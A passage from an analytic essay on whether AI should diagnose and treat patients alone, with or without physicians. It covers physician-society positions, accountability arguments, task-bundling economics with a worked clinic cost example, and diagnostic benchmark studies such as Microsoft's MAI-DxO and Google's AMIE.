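- Clinical judgment. The physician weighs evidence and competing risks against what the particular patient wants, and is accountable for the decision.
- Leading the evolution of medical practice, which includes helping to settle what work should stay with physicians and what can go to other staff, to patients or to software.
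- Stewardship of technology. Physicians help evaluate the tools and step in when one fails a patient.
- Advancing the profession, above all by training new physicians who have enough expertise of their own to oversee AI.

The AMA says it is not trying to preserve every task that physicians perform today, which is a bigger concession than its public statements usually suggest. Only the first two responsibilities involve care that Mrs. Doyle would receive in the consulting room. Physicians could carry out the other three without looking at her case, for example by writing the rules for an autonomous system and auditing a sample of its decisions, and her care would still come from AI alone. The AMA's case for reviewing each patient's care therefore depends on trust and judgment. The framework asserts that technology can't supply these but gives no evidence. The AMA also speaks for people whose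 incomes depend on the answer, just as the Khoslas' investments do.

The AMA's John Whyte asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Probably no one would, but chest pain may call for an urgent procedure, and the *JAMA* essay leaves procedures to people.

The ACP is more specific about where AI may act alone. Its 2024 policy, which ACP's *Quick Look* summarizes, was that AI should complement physicians' decisions and not replace them. According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), a new ACP ethics paper of August 2026 accepts autonomous AI if its use is rare and limited to simple, low-risk decisions, and if a clinician can always step in. Renewing a prescription that a stable patient has taken for years might qualify, but choosing drugs for Mrs. Doyle, with her kidneys at half capacity, surely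 wouldn't. The *JAMA* essay's confident claim covers only "some" workflows, so the two positions overlap a little. They differ on how far AI should go beyond the easy cases.

Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports the ACP's argument that AI cannot be accountable to patients, appreciate their values over time, or form a therapeutic alliance (the working bond between patient and clinician). The claim about values looks vulnerable, because software that stored everything Mrs. Doyle had said about her treatment over six years might track her wishes better than a busy physician. The paper also cites survey data showing that nearly 60% of Americans are uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI in their own care. Since that discomfort is with hybrid care, the data hardly show that patients want physicians to use AI.

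Like Emanuel and colleagues, the ACP worries that physicians who use AI will lose their skills, but it reaches the opposite conclusion. Emanuel and colleagues count the decline they expect as a reason to rely on AI alone. The ACP considers it an ethical duty for physicians to maintain their skills, because patients are harmed when the system errs and the physician can no longer tell. As epocrates notes, the ACP also wants the time AI saves to go into longer visits rather than more visits, but that is largely up to employers.

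A joint statement in September 2026 exposed a weakness in this view. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, had told a conference that AI can give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country." He argued that AI can read a thousand-page record, while a physician with six minutes for a visit can't. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that the AMA, the ACP and four other societies objected the next day that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust." They also objected to the suggestion that physicians can't be trusted to decide without consulting AI first. But a physician who consults AI before deciding is giving hybrid care, and if hybrid care is the best care, a physician who never consults AI is giving worse care. The societies seem reluctant to say so. Many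 of their members may already have decided in favor of using AI. In an AMA survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 81% reported using it professionally.

### Who answers for the decision

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School argue that physicians should have the final say, but they do not claim that physicians are more accurate than AI. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarizes their commentary, which appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that October. They accept that AI can match or exceed physicians at diagnosing from written cases and electronic health records, but they argue that deciding what to do next has no single correct answer. Trials often leave out patients like Mrs. Doyle, who has three diseases, and a patient's goals may differ from what a trial measured. She might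 prefer some breathlessness to a dose of diuretic that puts her kidneys at risk. They write that departing from the textbook is often good medicine, but that "someone must answer for that deviation."

The commentary concludes that the physician's lasting role is accountability, which means taking on the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the result. It says this accountability is real only if the physician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in its outcome, and that none of this can pass to AI, however accurate AI becomes. Whether that is right depends on whether "cannot" refers to AI's abilities, to morality or to how institutions work now, and the commentary draws on all three.

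Whether AI can weigh a patient's circumstances is a question of ability, so tests could prove Parsons and Rodman wrong. AI already does some of this. Wachter told KevinMD that he can ask a language model about the dose of a blood thinner for an 82-year-old who has a clot in the lung, a past stomach or bowel bleed, weak kidneys and a weight of 243 pounds, and get about the same answer a colleague would give. Mrs. Doyle's goals are harder to learn than her weight, but she can state them. She also makes the final choice of which risk to take, no matter who explains it to her.

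The argument about stakes is also partly a claim about ability. Parsons and Rodman write that a clinician who will have to answer for the result weighs options differently from "a system with nothing to lose." That is very likely true, but it doesn't mean she weighs them better. Wachter (2026), in *Healthcare's Alignment Problem*, describes a 45-year-old man with a week of ordinary back pain, for whom nearly every guideline advises against an MRI scan. An AI that a hospital had tuned to avoid malpractice suits might recommend the scan anyway. A physician who fears a suit might recommend it too, because she has something to lose.

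Wachter's larger point in that essay may be a better reason to keep a physician involved. He agrees that most clinical decisions have several defensible answers, and adds that somebody has to choose which of them the AI will favor. He imagines an Alzheimer's drug that costs $250,000 a year and slows the disease by several months. An AI set to recommend anything that might help the individual would always recommend the drug, while an insurer would prefer a different setting. Either setting would affect every patient at once. A physician who sees that it doesn't suit her patient can object. Physicians have conflicts of interest too, as Wachter acknowledges, but thousands of them are unlikely to share exactly the same ones.

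However accurate an AI system became, it couldn't lose a license or sincerely apologize, so somebody else has to answer to Mrs. Doyle if the drug harms her. That doesn't have to be a physician who reviewed her case. A legislature could make the AI's developer pay for injuries, or require a medical director to answer for everything the system does. To that extent, the search for an individual clinician to hold responsible is a feature of present institutions, which can change.

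The remaining claim is moral, and it is the strongest part of the argument. A patient may reasonably want a person who thought about her case before acting and who will face her if it goes badly. That preference is reasonable whatever the test scores, but it isn't evidence that a physician's involvement will make her healthier. Another patient might just as reasonably choose the safer plan, even if no individual is responsible for it.

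Much of what is called hybrid care, such as signing AI-drafted prescriptions in bulk, fails the condition that the physician must reason about each decision. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls Michelle Mello, a legal scholar at Stanford, asking whether it is fair for a physician to be sued when the AI goes wrong if it was right the last 20 times and the physician has learned to trust it. When a physician relies on the AI in this way, the patient has someone to blame for an error but does not get the careful second judgment that Parsons and Rodman have in mind.

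### Better scores and better care

Accountability aside, Emanuel and colleagues could still be right that AI alone leaves patients healthier. Ranji, a physician, doubts in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that the studies they rely on can show this. He argues from the history of quality improvement, the decades-long effort to measure and improve hospitals and clinics. The field follows Avedis Donabedian in sorting its measures into structures, processes and outcomes. For Mrs. Doyle, a structure is the clinic's ultrasound machine, a process is ordering the scan and prescribing the recommended drug, and an outcome is whether she can climb her stairs and stay out of the hospital.

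Processes are the easiest to score, so health systems measured them and tried to raise the scores. Some processes were strongly linked to better outcomes. Others spread widely on weak evidence, and the measures often missed things such as trust and unintended harm. Most comparisons of AI with physicians also score processes, such as asking the right questions or following a guideline. Like the consultant in the doorman problem, researchers who rely on these scores can miss parts of the job that are harder to measure. The same objection applies to part of the case against physicians, since prescribing a drug on the Beers list is a process failure that may or may not hurt the patient.

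Ranji's example is a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, published in *Nature Medicine*, that tested a decision-support system built on a language model. The system improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but it made no difference to how often treatment failed, which was the trial's main outcome.

One trial can't establish that better processes never help, and many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, which makes a benefit hard to detect. But the trial is at least as much of a problem for Wachter's side as for Emanuel's, because the Kenyan system advised clinicians, who still made the decisions. The care that failed to improve outcomes was therefore much closer to hybrid care than to AI alone.

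## The view that the outcome depends on whether the job can be split

Emanuel and Wachter argue about who would make better decisions for patients. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu ask what it would cost to take the decisions out of a physician's job and leave her the rest. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (2026), they argue that AI's effect on an occupation depends both on which tasks AI can do and on how costly it is to separate those tasks from the others. By "bundle" they mean the different kinds of work in one job, not the knowledge of several specialties.

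Their argument doesn't depend on AI being bad at medicine. Garicano told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that even if the technology stopped improving tomorrow, AI could take over many knowledge tasks, including some in diagnosis. He doubts that it would take over the jobs too, because employers pay for jobs rather than tasks.

The idea goes back to Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist when people could contract with one another for each piece of work. He answered that arranging everything by contract costs too much. As the journalist Peter Coy explains in *May Your Job Be Messy*, Garicano and his co-authors apply the same question to a single job, asking why one person diagnoses the patient, files the paperwork and reassures the family. Their answer, much like Becker and Murphy's, is that splitting the work among several people would require too much coordination.

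### Helping with a task or taking it away

In the model, a job consists of two tasks, which for a physician could be reasoning and everything else. AI can assist with the reasoning while the physician still does both tasks, or it can do the reasoning alone while a person does the rest. A job is a strong bundle if its tasks are costly to separate and a weak bundle if separating them is cheap.

In hybrid care, the AI assists Mrs. Doyle's physician, who sees its suggestion of heart failure during the visit, asks about the pillows, presses her shin and chooses the drug. In the split version, the AI questions Mrs. Doyle and settles on the diagnosis and the drug, and somebody else examines her, explains the plan and gets the insurer's approval. That person needs to know what the AI concluded and why, and the AI needs the findings from the examination. Which version is cheaper depends on how much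 this handover costs.

Suppose, for example, that a physician costs a clinic $4 a minute, and a visit with AI help takes her 24 minutes, or $96. AI help has already reduced the reasoning to 4 of those minutes. If AI does the reasoning separately, the other 20 minutes of work remain, plus the handover, so splitting saves money only if the handover takes less than 4 minutes. In that time the physician would have to read what the AI had asked Mrs. Doyle, see why it suspected heart failure, and report her own findings from the lungs, neck and shins. If this took 10 minutes, the split visit would cost $120.

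If a nurse who costs $1.50 a minute does the remaining work, splitting the visit saves money as long as the handover takes less than 44 minutes. The table gives the cost of the split visit. The visit costs $96 if the physician does all of it.

| Length of handover | Physician does the remaining work | Nurse does the remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| None | $80 | $30 |
| 4 minutes | $96 | $36 |
| 10 minutes | $120 | $45 |
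| 44 minutes | $256 | $96 |

In general, let $w$ be the physician's cost per minute, $v$ the cost per minute of whoever does the remaining work, $T$ the length of the assisted visit and $R$ the minutes of work that remain. Splitting saves money if the handover $h$ is short enough that

$$h < \frac{w}{v}\,T - R.$$

Both columns of the table have the same tasks and differ only in the wage of the person doing the rest of the work. So the same job can be a strong bundle when the alternative is a physician working alongside a separate AI, but a weak one when the alternative is a nurse.

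AI also changes how much a broad job costs. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), another economic model of job design, employers weigh the skill that a broad job demands against the handovers that narrow jobs require. A broad job wastes skill because the employer pays for the rarest skill even during tasks that don't use it. In the invented clinic, the physician spends 20 minutes of each visit on work the nurse could do, at $2.50 a minute more than the nurse, which wastes $50 a visit. But checking AI's output often takes less time and skill than doing the work, which makes a broad job cheaper to keep together. AI can therefore push employers toward broader jobs as well as narrower ones. A nurse's job, for example, might cover more of the visit than it does now.

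The example leaves out the price of the AI and assumes that the nurse is as quick as the physician. It also leaves out accuracy, which Emanuel and his co-authors would say matters most. Suppose that keeping the physician out of the reasoning prevented one serious error in 1,000 visits, and that each error cost $20,000. That would save $20 a visit, so the physician's handover could take up to 9 minutes before the split cost more than it saved. If the handover lost facts such as the ibuprofen, the limit would be lower.

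### Pay and employment

In a strong bundle, AI makes the worker better at the job, and she still sells the whole service and keeps the larger share of what it earns. In a weak bundle, her job narrows and workers lose part of that share. Whether they also lose jobs depends on demand. A cheaper service may attract more customers, and Garicano and colleagues find that AI displaces labor in the usual way only once demand is inelastic enough, meaning that customers don't buy much more when the price falls. In the invented clinic, a two-minute handover would cut the physician's time from 24 minutes to 22, so visits would have to rise by about 9% to keep her equally busy. If the nurse does the remaining work, extra visits add to nurses' work.

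Pay also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that a job's wage follows its most expert task, as long as the market price of each level of expertise stays the same. Drawing on the economic literature, Serôdio writes in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* that removing tasks that need little expertise raises wages and reduces employment, while removing expert tasks does the reverse. If physicians hand over only prior authorization forms, they might be better paid but fewer in number. If they hand over diagnosis, more people can do the remaining work, and pay should fall. Licensing would slow that fall as long as the law reserved that work for physicians.

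This is why Garicano considers unbundling a bigger threat to workers than automation. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of his Princeton talk, describes the danger that only "shells of jobs" remain, that many people can do and nobody needs to pay much for.

Garicano's main examples come from outside medicine. *The task is not the job*, an essay in his newsletter Silicon Continent, describes how online booking affected travel agents. Searching for flights and issuing tickets were easy to separate from the rest of the job, and employment in the trade is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak. The remaining agents moved upmarket and began charging for planning. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano's interpretation is that online booking took over the weak part of the job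 and left agents the strong part, although average pay would also have risen if the worst-paid agents had left.

Accountants fit the theory better. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability that computers would automate accounting and auditing at 94%. The United States still has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and official projections show their number growing by 5% through 2034, while the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks falls by 6%. Accountants interpret tax law for particular clients and sign audits that banks rely on. In Gans's model, too, bundling can protect the top job while the job of the less expert workers who used to do the automated task disappears. A clinic might likewise keep its physicians but no longer employ clerks to fill in insurers' forms.

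These cases are suggestive, but Garicano chose them knowing how they had turned out, which makes it easy to call a bundle strong because the job survived. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, note that direct evidence of AI reshaping the bundles of tasks in real projects is limited. They compared what people do with ChatGPT with what clients hire freelancers to do. In 43 of 63 categories of work, the results fit simple substitution, with work relatively common in ChatGPT losing share on Upwork or work less common in ChatGPT gaining it. Postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. AI-related projects also combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before, and their fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher than those of other projects of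 the same type. That is consistent with AI regrouping tasks, but a freelance posting is usually work that a client has already found a way to separate from its own staff's jobs, which is much harder to do in medicine.

### Why a physician's job might hold together

Garicano's essay gives three traits that make a bundle stronger, one of which is that nobody can tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. For example, a man who comes in to renew his blood pressure pills might mention on his way out that his chest has felt tight on the stairs. If the clinic had classed him as routine and sent him to software, it would have to find him a person and an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), and take his history again. Garicano's co-author Wu found something similar at a customer service company in Hangzhou. After two years of using its own AI model, the company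 still needed people to notice what customers were not saying outright. A senior manager there said that separating such work from the routine would require "frequent switches between the AI and human modes."

This trait protects physicians less as AI learns more medicine, because combining the specialties in one system makes a physician's job easier to split. The parents in Becker and Murphy's example needed a general pediatrician because they didn't know which specialist to see. An AI system with the knowledge of every specialty could follow the man's case from his blood pressure to his heart without referring him to anyone. It would need a person only for steps that required hands or permission, such as the electrocardiogram.

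Another trait is that doing one task can make a worker better at the next. In Garicano's example, a radiologist who has talked to the patient and read the record interprets the scan better than a colleague who sees only the image. Mrs. Doyle's physician works this way throughout the visit. When a dent stays in the shin, the physician asks another question about salt and painkillers, and the answer changes what she looks for in the blood test.

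Some evidence for this view comes from general practice. In *Multitasking, Two-part Contracts, and Bunching*, Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández (2025) studied how family physicians in the United Kingdom managed chronic diseases under contracts that paid them for meeting targets. Some tasks were complements, meaning that effort on one made effort on the other more worthwhile, and none were substitutes. They conclude that health systems could gain a good deal by giving complementary tasks to one family physician instead of spreading them over specialists. This finding favors keeping certain tasks together, but a single AI system that did all of them might achieve the same gain.

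A lot depends on how much of what a physician learns from one task she can pass on. Gans points out that AI can change how tasks are grouped into jobs without automating any of them, by reducing the context people lose when work changes hands. An AI scribe that recorded all of Mrs. Doyle's visit would give the next person her exact words about the ibuprofen, but not how her physician interpreted her hesitation, unless the physician said it aloud. As such tools improve, they could cut a ten-minute handover to three minutes, which would be enough to make the split worthwhile in the invented clinic.

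The remaining trait is that it can be hard to say whose work was at fault when several people produce one result together. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz made this point about teams in general. Suppose Mrs. Doyle's kidney function drops two weeks after she starts her new drugs. The AI may have set the diuretic too high, or the nurse who examined her may have misjudged how much fluid she was carrying. She may also have kept taking ibuprofen because nobody made it clear enough that she had to stop. If one physician had done all of this, the clinic would at least know whom to ask.

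I think this is the weakest of the three as a defense of the physician's job.

Garicano's own example is a document that AI drafts and a human signs. Here the AI assists within a job, so blame can be hard to assign in hybrid care too. Software can also log what it recommended and what each person told it, which a physician working from memory cannot do. The difficulty of assigning blame gives a clinic a reason to make one party answerable for the whole result, but that party could be a company.

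In *The Impact of Organizational Boundaries on Healthcare Coordination and Utilization*, Agha, Ericson and Zhao studied patients whose primary care physicians had left the market. Patients who switched to a physician whose patients got their care from fewer organizations (by one standard deviation) used 21% less care. The result held after the researchers accounted for how many individual providers each patient saw, so the boundaries between organizations seem to increase the use of care themselves. Lower use doesn't necessarily mean better health, but the finding suggests that a clinic would find it easier to hand work to an AI system inside its own records than to one run by a separate company.

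The theory most needs a task-by-task estimate of handover costs. *Healthcare AI for Automation or Allocation?* (Ercole, 2026) takes a step toward one by using a language model to sort the tasks of health occupations by the main kind of coordination cost in each. However, this sorting doesn't show how many minutes a handover would take, and Garicano himself said in his Princeton talk that good research on which bundles will survive is lacking.

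### Decisions that no rule foresaw

Garicano thinks bundling is only part of the case for people, because organizations also have to settle conflicts. Suppose a hospital has one free intensive care bed. A surgeon wants it for a patient just out of a long operation, and an emergency physician wants it for a woman whose pneumonia is getting worse. Both patients meet the hospital's criteria, so somebody has to choose between them.

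The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore call the authority to make such choices residual decision rights, meaning the right to decide whatever contracts and procedures have left open. Garicano argues that estimating which patient would gain more from the bed is only part of the job, even if an AI system might do it better than anyone on duty. The person who decides also needs to know things that colleagues won't readily share, such as whether a particular surgeon always describes his patients as sicker than they are, and must bear the consequences if the choice goes badly. The colleague who loses has to accept the decision too, which is easier when the process looks fair and the decider is accountable.

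Parsons and Rodman hold that accountability can't pass to AI at all, but Garicano accepts that it could in principle. Human authority rests on professional licensing, company registers and courts that can compel testimony. These took centuries to build, and AI has no equivalents. Until it does, some human will have to hold the residual decision rights.

That is a good argument for having a physician in charge of the intensive care unit, but a much weaker one for having a physician in every consulting room, because a single medical director could settle the unforeseen cases of thousands of patients. Some of the conflicts would also disappear if one system did the work of several departments. Mrs. Doyle's cardiologist and nephrologist may disagree about her diuretic partly because each is responsible for a different organ, and a system responsible for both would have to weigh the heart against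 the kidneys itself.

### When one system does everything

The theory explains why removing one task from a job is costly. A system that does every task avoids that cost because the job isn't split and no work has to be handed over. Serôdio, who defends the idea that bundles protect workers, concedes that automation still happens once AI can do all the tasks more cheaply, though he thinks that point may come slowly or never. He adds that people might keep some work even then. If computing power were scarce, the best use of it would be on tasks where AI's advantage was greatest, with the others left to humans.

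Employers may also move faster as that point approaches. The economist Alex Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that bringing AI into an existing organization is expensive, so a firm is more willing to pay for it if it can automate a whole job rather than a single task. Jobs with few tasks are therefore the most exposed to automation.

AI is nowhere near doing every task in a physician's job, because physical examinations and operations still need people, but a single visit may involve only a few tasks. When a patient on a stable dose has a video appointment to review her cholesterol results, she needs no physical examination, only questions, a decision, an explanation and an order. An AI system with permission to place the order could do all of it. A clinic can therefore divide its work by patient instead of by task, giving some whole visits to AI and the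 rest to physicians. This would avoid handovers within the AI's visits, but the clinic would have to sort patients correctly and rescue those it had sorted wrongly, like the man with the tight chest. Emanuel and his co-authors forecast something close to this when they say that AI alone will be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows, and the theory of bundles is consistent with that forecast.

Others doubt that anyone can list all the tasks in a job. In remarks that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in 2025 that he knew of no identified task at which radiologists beat AI, yet their numbers were still growing. He suggested that the model of jobs as bundles of tasks may be incomplete, and that it seems plausible mainly for jobs we don't understand as well as our own. This is Wachter's doorman argument applied to radiologists. Rules that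 require a physician's signature could also explain why AI hasn't replaced them, so the case doesn't prove that their job includes unlisted tasks. But it is a reason not to conclude that AI can do a whole job just because it has passed a test on each listed task.

### Physicians for procedures, AI for counsel

Clinics that split the job have to decide where to split it. John Lantos, a pediatrician and bioethicist, bases his answer in *Humans for technique, chatbots for understanding* on his experience as a heart patient. A monitor showed that he was having runs of ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly heart rhythm. He consulted many cardiologists, who offered him a pacemaker, an implantable defibrillator or drugs without making it very clear which was right for him. One told him he was in an "evidence-free zone." A study of his heart's electrical system found no source for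 the rhythm, but his doctors still destroyed some scar tissue from an old heart attack and implanted a monitor, after which the runs stopped.

Lantos also asked ChatGPT to describe his prospects, first as an optimist would and then as a pessimist would. In the optimistic version, many patients like him live for decades with treatment. In the pessimistic one, his scarring and his abnormal rhythm each raised his risk of death. He found both honest, and he could ask follow-up questions at his own pace. He concluded that his doctors had been excellent at the procedures but that the chatbot had been better at helping him understand. If his experience is typical, he writes, AI will gather the data, present the options, counsel the patient and discuss the prognosis, and doctors will insert the stents.

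This reverses the usual assumption that machines will take the technical work and leave the human side to people. Physicians would also keep only a small part of their current work, since major procedures account for a small share of what they bill Medicare, although minor procedures would add to that. The evidence is the experience of one patient, a physician who could judge the answers, and someone without his training might ask only for the optimist.

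Splitting the job may also have more drawbacks than it seems. Lantos's doctors had to decide what to do after their study found no source for the rhythm, and the people who had just done the study were well placed to decide. What the operator sees during a procedure often changes the plan. A cardiologist who only inserted stents would still need the judgment to know when not to insert one, but would have fewer chances to develop it.

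Lantos has also defended nearly the opposite position. In *After the Aura*, Lantos (2026) writes that no algorithm can keep an uncertain decision "steady enough to make" for a frightened patient, as a doctor does. He expects doctors to become interpreters who know enough medicine to evaluate the AI's output, know enough about the patient to explain it to her, and are willing to disagree with it in front of her. His own case is awkward for his claim about algorithms, because he was frightened and facing an uncertain decision, and by his account the chatbot helped him more than the doctors did. Still, in both essays he holds that a physician's value no longer lies in knowing things that patients can't look up.

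### AI with a nurse

The other proposal is to give the remaining work to someone less expensive. In his essay, Garicano describes a nurse practitioner (a nurse with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe) who uses AI to handle cases that used to require a doctor. He presents this as a case of AI raising productivity inside a bundle without displacing the worker. That is true of the nurse practitioner, but the doctor who used to see those patients might be displaced. In his Princeton talk, Garicano called this arrangement "AI above," because the AI supplies the expertise while a less-trained worker still makes the decision. In "AI below," by contrast, one expert directs many AI systems. He thinks "AI above" could help restore the middle class, because expert knowledge is concentrated in fewer people than the ability to comfort someone or to work with one's hands.

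Prasad applies the idea to cancer care, where he thinks a nurse could do much of the comforting that oncologists do now. He imagines Emanuel and his co-authors proposing to pair AI with a local nurse, chosen for the best bedside manner, who visits the patient at home, and arguing that this is better than a trip to a specialist's cold office in Cleveland.

Prasad is right that comfort and specialist knowledge don't have to come from the same person, and few hospitals choose oncologists for their bedside manner. But the two can't be entirely separated. A crying patient may ask whether another round of chemotherapy is worth it, and the nurse then has to answer, consult the AI or promise that somebody will call. If the AI can answer well through a tablet in the patient's home, the nurse can hand the question over quickly. If the patient wants to hear the answer from the person who chose the treatment,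 the nurse can't arrange that, because the AI chose it.

Who makes the decision also matters. A nurse practitioner who reviews the AI's plan and can change it does the physician's job in hybrid care, but with less training to catch the AI's mistakes. If a nurse only examines the patient, comforts her and carries out the plan, the AI alone makes the decision.

The invented clinic shows why administrators will find either version tempting. With a 4-minute handover, the nurse's visit costs $36 instead of the physician's $96, which leaves $60 for the clinic, the insurer, the patient and the AI's developer to divide. Some patients will need the physician too. If a quarter of all patients had to start again with a full physician visit, the split would still save money with any handover under 28 minutes. If half did, the limit would be 12 minutes, and if more than about 69% did, the split would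 save nothing even if the handover took no time. Patients with three diseases, like Mrs. Doyle, are the most likely to be sent on to the physician, unless the AI can reason about hearts, kidneys and diabetes together as well as her specialists do.

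## Whether one system can match many specialists on prepared cases

Much of the dispute depends on whether one AI system can combine the knowledge of many specialties and reason with it. Most of the evidence comes from prepared cases, meaning written or acted cases whose facts people selected and checked beforehand. AI systems have beaten physicians on such cases by wide margins. But nearly all of those physicians were generalists working alone, so the results are much better evidence that AI can beat a generalist than that it can match a cardiologist or a nephrologist.

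### One model in five roles

Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) comes closest to combining many clinicians in one system. An orchestrator is software that gives a language model a series of roles and passes information between them. Existing medical AI typically receives all of a patient's symptoms and results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO starts with almost no information about the patient and has to choose what to ask.

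In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built a test of diagnostic skill from 304 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, which come from conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital. At these conferences, an expert physician works from a patient's history and early test results to a final diagnosis (*Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, 2023). The journal prints the cases as puzzles, usually with an answer confirmed by pathology.

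Each case in the test opens with two or three sentences. In one case, a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina has a fever, too little oxygen in his blood and shadows on his lung scans. The physician or AI can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case, because in early trials the reply "Not Available" was a clue that people were on the wrong track. A third model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, since the patient's treatment would be largely the same as for the correct diagnosis.

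Physicians' checks on the language models used as referees were reassuring. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Physicians who graded a sample of the answers themselves mostly agreed with the automatic grader, and when they disagreed, the grader had usually been too strict.

Inside MAI-DxO, one language model plays five clinicians:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest conditions and updates their probabilities after each finding.
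- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best distinguish between those conditions.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could rule it out.
- Dr. Stewardship objects to expensive tests when a cheaper one would give the same information.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the tests exist and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

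The five debate and then agree to ask a question, order a test or stop. In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, working without the orchestrator, suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain waves, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons from the first round, asked about hand sanitizer and reached the right diagnosis for $795. The same kind of question uncovers Mrs. Doyle's ibuprofen, although she has to be asked twice and the gatekeeper answers the first time.

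The five roles divide up the work of diagnosing, not medical specialties such as cardiology and nephrology, and all of them draw their medical knowledge from the same language model. That model also supplies most of the accuracy. By itself, o3 got 78.6% of the cases right at an average cost of $7,850 in visits and tests. With the panel, it got 81.9% right, a gain too small to be statistically significant, but the cost fell to $4,735. (A version that ran several panels and chose among their answers reached 85.5%.) Weaker models gained more from the panel. So o3 could already reason across specialties before Microsoft organized it into a team, and organizing it mainly lowered the cost of diagnosis. This is close to the one-member team that Becker and Murphy's model predicts when specializing brings no gain.

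### What the physicians had to work with

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They attempted the 56 most recent cases, which the developers had kept aside while building the system, and got 19.9% right on average. The best physician got 41%. The AI figures above cover all 304 cases, but the AI systems tended to do slightly better on the 56, so using the full set doesn't make them look better against the physicians.

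The physicians worked without colleagues, books or the internet. Nori and colleagues banned searches because the answers are online, but no physician would normally work on a case this strange without such help. The researchers also asked the physicians to finish as many cases as they could, and they spent about 12 minutes on each.

The peer-reviewed version, published in *Science* in October 2026, removes part of this handicap. The system, now running on OpenAI's GPT-5, got 83.2% of the journal cases right, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). Physicians got 22% right unaided and 36.1% with reference materials. Books and websites added about 14 points, which left physicians 47 points behind the system. To close that gap, consulting colleagues would have to help more than three times as much as the reference materials did.

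A team of specialists might do better than the individual physicians in the study, since a rare disease that baffles a generalist may be familiar to a specialist who sees it every year. The study didn't test this. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians and left out specialist teams. Nori and colleagues themselves write that it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to master the full range of such cases, and they ask whether the right comparison is a single physician or a hospital's whole team. That depends on whose work the AI would be doing. Mrs. Doyle's first visit is to a generalist, so beating a generalist matters there, but an AI meant to save her trips to three specialists has to be compared with those specialists.

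The *Science* version added 325 cases of patients admitted to a hospital from the emergency department, which are more typical of what physicians see. The system got 80.3% right and the physicians 46.8%, so the gap narrowed to about 34 points. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) adds that the orchestrator's own benefits were limited in emergency cases. The gap would probably narrow further in ordinary office visits, where Singh and colleagues' charts implied a diagnostic error in only about 2.4% of visits, too few for an AI to lead by 34 points.

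The essay by Emanuel and his co-authors also relies on a test of o3 without an orchestrator. Medical Economics reports that o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex published cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of 302. The physicians' score appears to come from the earlier work on differential diagnosis, which drew on conference cases from 2013 to 2023. Comparing scores on different sets of cases is sloppy, but the mismatch probably doesn't explain the result. o3 got about 226 of the 377 cases right. If the 302 cases are a subset of those, as Medical Economics describes them, o3 got at least 151 of them right, or 50%, even if it got all 75 of the extra cases right. A more serious worry is that some of the older cases may have been in o3's training data. MAI-DxO's results on the 56 newest cases, most of them published after its models' training data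 ended, make it unlikely that memorization explains much of the lead.

### Acted patients and emergency records

Written cases leave out the conversation with the patient. Google developed the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a language model system for medical interviews, and tested it in simulated consultations in a study published in *Nature* in 2025. Trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios from several specialties, typing to either AMIE or one of 20 primary care physicians without knowing which. Specialists who read the transcripts rated AMIE favorably for eliciting the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the physicians. The favorable ratings were 85% and 50% for taking the medical history, and 88% and 35% for asking about symptoms in other parts of the body.

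These results strengthen the comparison with chess, but the format suited AMIE. Physicians rarely interview patients by typing, and software can ask thirty routine questions without falling behind schedule. A physician who skips the questions about the bowels of a patient with a sore wrist loses marks for completeness and may have lost nothing else. The actors also had scripts, so there was always a definite answer for the interviewer to find. (Google has since tried AMIE with real patients.)

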